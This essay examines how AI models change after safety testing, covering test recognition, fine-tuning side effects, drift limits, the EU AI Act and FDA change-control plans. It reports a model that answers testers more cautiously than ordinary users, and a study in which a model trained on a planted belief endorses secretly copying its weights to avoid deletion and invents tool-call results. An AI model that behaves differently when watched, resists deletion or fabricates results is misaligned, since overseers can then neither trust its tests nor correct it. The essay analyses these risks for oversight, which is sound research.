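Finally, CodeBot may learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Testing it more often could make this worse, because a model that trains on its test conversations can learn to pass tests instead of becoming safer. Developers can keep their own test conversations out of the training data, but they may not recognise conversations with outside testers.

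None of these changes requires an attacker. Later training changes the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests, so catastrophic forgetting can affect safety training as well as facts. The GPT-4o update that flattered users shows that training on approval can cause a change that a developer's tests miss. CodeBot is invented, though, so it doesn't show how fast a real assistant would change. During ordinary training before release, a model could also learn to recognise tests, and freezing it afterwards would not help.

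### Why a frozen model's test also ages

Freezing a model's weights fixes how it responds to each input, but not which inputs it receives. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary requests and to 5% of evasive requests, which are worded to get around its refusals. If 1% of requests are evasive, about 0.15% of all answers are harmful. If a successful wording spreads online and the evasive share rises to 20%, the same weights produce harmful answers about 1.1% of the time, roughly seven times the earlier rate.

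New tools have a similar effect. A frozen CodeBot with access to a terminal can run an attack, read the error message and try again. A test of its written answers would not have covered this. A stored note that a user works in security could weaken its refusals in every later conversation with that user. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a new X-ray machine changes the format or look of the images a model receives.

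The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is therefore too optimistic when it treats a frozen model's test as valid until the next update. But testers can reuse much of their work on a frozen model. If they know the 0.1% and 5% failure rates, they can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of requests. If the developer adds a tool, they can concentrate on what that tool makes possible. After a change in the weights, either rate may be wrong.

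### How harmless training material changes other behaviour

Training a model on one short text can affect its answers on unrelated subjects. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes experiments with 1,320 texts, many of them deliberately strange. After training on a single text that involved the colour vermilion, a model used the word for human skin, sand and polluted water, describing the water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Before training, it had given different answers with high confidence.

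The researchers could predict the size of this effect from the probability the model gave to the key word before training, and this held in three model families. They also tested two remedies, one that rewrites the text to introduce the surprising word more gradually and one that discards part of the update. These reduced the effect by 50% to 95%, and the models still learned the new information.

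Other experiments, reported in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found narrower damage. Researchers trained a model on reasoning tasks about people's lives. When the facts about deaths in one type of task were unfamiliar to the model, it scored 0.09 on that type, compared with 0.68 when all the training facts were familiar. Its scores on eleven other reasoning tests differed by less than 0.02 between the two cases. The unfamiliar facts weakened the model's attention to the important names in a question, and this effect could spread to questions with similar wording. Adding some familiar facts late in training largely repaired the damage.

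The amount of training matters too. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that a model did best on separate test questions when it had learned most of the familiar examples in its training data but only a few of the unfamiliar ones. Both studies measured factual answers, not refusals or other safety behaviour.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a small 2026 project, is more directly about safety. Its author invented a 2027 report in which a research consortium concludes that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons. The author then trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 6,903 artificial documents that treated the report as real, and asked it 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen bitcoin from its user. The share of answers that sided with the AI system rose from almost zero to 38%.

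The author also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model questions another and a third scores the conversation. The audit covered seven scenarios, usually with five conversations each. In an interview about AI welfare, the retrained model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. It applied the report's conclusion to itself, although that conclusion covered only 11 of the 14 systems the report assessed, all from 2027. In five workplace scenarios, including one that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive, it behaved much like the original model. In the remaining scenario it invented tool-call results, a behavior that had little to do with the planted belief.

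The belief often affected the model's answers only when something in the conversation was related to the report. When a user asked about deleting an annoying language model, the retrained model's answer was that this was generally fine. After the user added that the language model was a "long-horizon agent", a term from the report, the retrained model's answer raised the possibility that deleting it might be like ending a person's life. A tester who asked only the first question would have found nothing unusual.

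The project also supports the case against relying on frozen weights. Putting a summary of the report into the original model's prompt made it side with the AI even more often than training did. A frozen model that retrieves a persuasive document may therefore change its behaviour as much as one that trains on it. The project covered only one model and one belief, and did not include the longer audits on the prompted version.

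### Limits on drift and other remedies

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version. Distance between the weights is easy to calculate but predicts behaviour poorly, since the same amount of change can be harmless in one place and serious in another. Measuring the change in behaviour is more useful. For example, a regulator could require a new test when a model's share of flattering answers moves 2 percentage points from that of the tested version. A model whose share rises by 0.2 points every five hours would reach that limit in about two days.

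Such a limit needs a large test because chance affects the measured refusal rate. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, chance typically shifts the measured rate by 1.4 percentage points in a test with 100 requests, and by 0.14 points in one with 10,000. The limit also covers only behaviour that testers thought to measure, and few would think to ask about the colour of polluted water.

Some developers already test every update. Cursor, for example, tests each new version of its Composer model before release, even when versions are only hours apart. Outsiders can check for unannounced changes by sending a model the same short prompt every hour and recording the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A change in those probabilities can prompt a new test, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less safe.

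Partial logs of updates exist, such as the records that ByteDance's recommendation system keeps for training. Similar records could help investigators decide whether harmful behaviour came from a model's original training or from later learning. But they would show only what the model trained on. In the vermilion example, a log would contain the text about vermilion but not the model's new answers about skin and sand. Before training, developers could estimate such side effects from the probabilities that predicted them in the 1,320-text experiments, and add the estimates to the log.

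Separating stable components from learning ones is mostly a research idea. LoRA makes an update removable, but freezing the weights that produce refusals doesn't keep the refusals the same, because the answer also depends on other weights that can still change. Suppose an assistant gives each word in a request a number and refuses if the total is below zero. The number for "exploit" is frozen at −5. If the assistant learns to raise the number for "authorised" from 0 to +6, it will accept a request that contains both words. A separate frozen model that checks finished answers would be better protected from such changes, but its test would still become outdated.

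Another suggestion is to monitor the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts, and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist, because current methods assume that the model does not change.

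Learning may also make a model's internal signals harder to read. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes, simple programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. After training on false facts, the probes were less able to separate true statements from false ones. A monitor built for the original model could become less reliable as the model learns, so the monitor would need continued testing too.

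### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that existing laws assume a clear line between development and deployment. The EU's AI Act does rely on assessments before release, but it also has rules for "high-risk" systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include certain biometric systems and some AI components of products such as medical devices.

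Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under Recital 128, a modification is substantial if it changes the system's purpose or may affect its compliance with the Act, as a new software architecture might. Changes that a system makes by learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation.

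For example, a provider might document that a system for screening benefit claims will adjust its scoring every week, within stated limits and with an error rate below 4%. Adjustments within those limits would not require a new assessment, but if learning pushed the error rate to 6%, the system would be outside the range the provider assessed. The Act therefore allows something like a drift limit. However, for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including this one, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the same company can choose the limits and decide whether they are safe.

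Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lives, and that providers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Providers of systems that keep learning must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the benefits system learned only from claims it had selected for investigation, it would never receive examples of fraud from the claims it passed. Recital 155 presents monitoring after release as a way to deal more quickly with the risks of continued learning.

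Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits screening. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The part of the Act that contains Article 43 is not listed among the postponed parts, but the requirements that an assessment has to check are.

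Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives some providers a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when an update would improve it.

Providers also lack detailed guidance on which changes are substantial. The EU's AI Office was still preparing it in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a *Robustness guideline* with a chapter on how systems that keep learning can degrade and what providers can do about it.

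### One medical device update in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes when they first submit a device for approval. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's guidance, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the agency published a draft of the guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It issued the current version in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

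Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults. It expects hospitals to buy new X-ray machines, so its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from them. The software's purpose and patient group must stay the same. The plan requires tests on images that were not in the training data, including 300 images of collapsed lungs from the new machines and 300 from older ones. It also identifies the main risk, that retraining might make the software less accurate on images from older machines. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device.

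A year later, several hospitals install a new machine, and the software begins to miss more cases. The company retrains it on a mix of old and new images and runs the tests in the plan.

| Test | Requirement in the plan | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, new machine | At least 92% | 84% | 94% |
| Collapsed lungs found, older machines | A fall of no more than 3 points | 93% | 92% |
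| False alarms on healthy lungs | No more than 6% | 5% | 5% |

The new version passes, so the company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases the software in stages, without a new submission to the FDA. If the score on older machines had fallen to 88%, the company could not have released this version under the plan. With 300 images, chance typically shifts each of the first two scores by about 1.5 points, so a much stricter limit on how far the score may fall would need a larger test.

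The plan does not cover every improvement the company might want. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission. In this example, reading children's X-rays or looking for pneumonia would fall outside the plan, because the FDA reviewed neither.

The plan also assumes that the company tests each version before doctors use it. Software that updated its weights after every X-ray could meet that condition only if the company held back each change until the tests were complete. The software would then be a frozen device with very frequent retraining, and the company would need a steady supply of new test images with reliable diagnoses.
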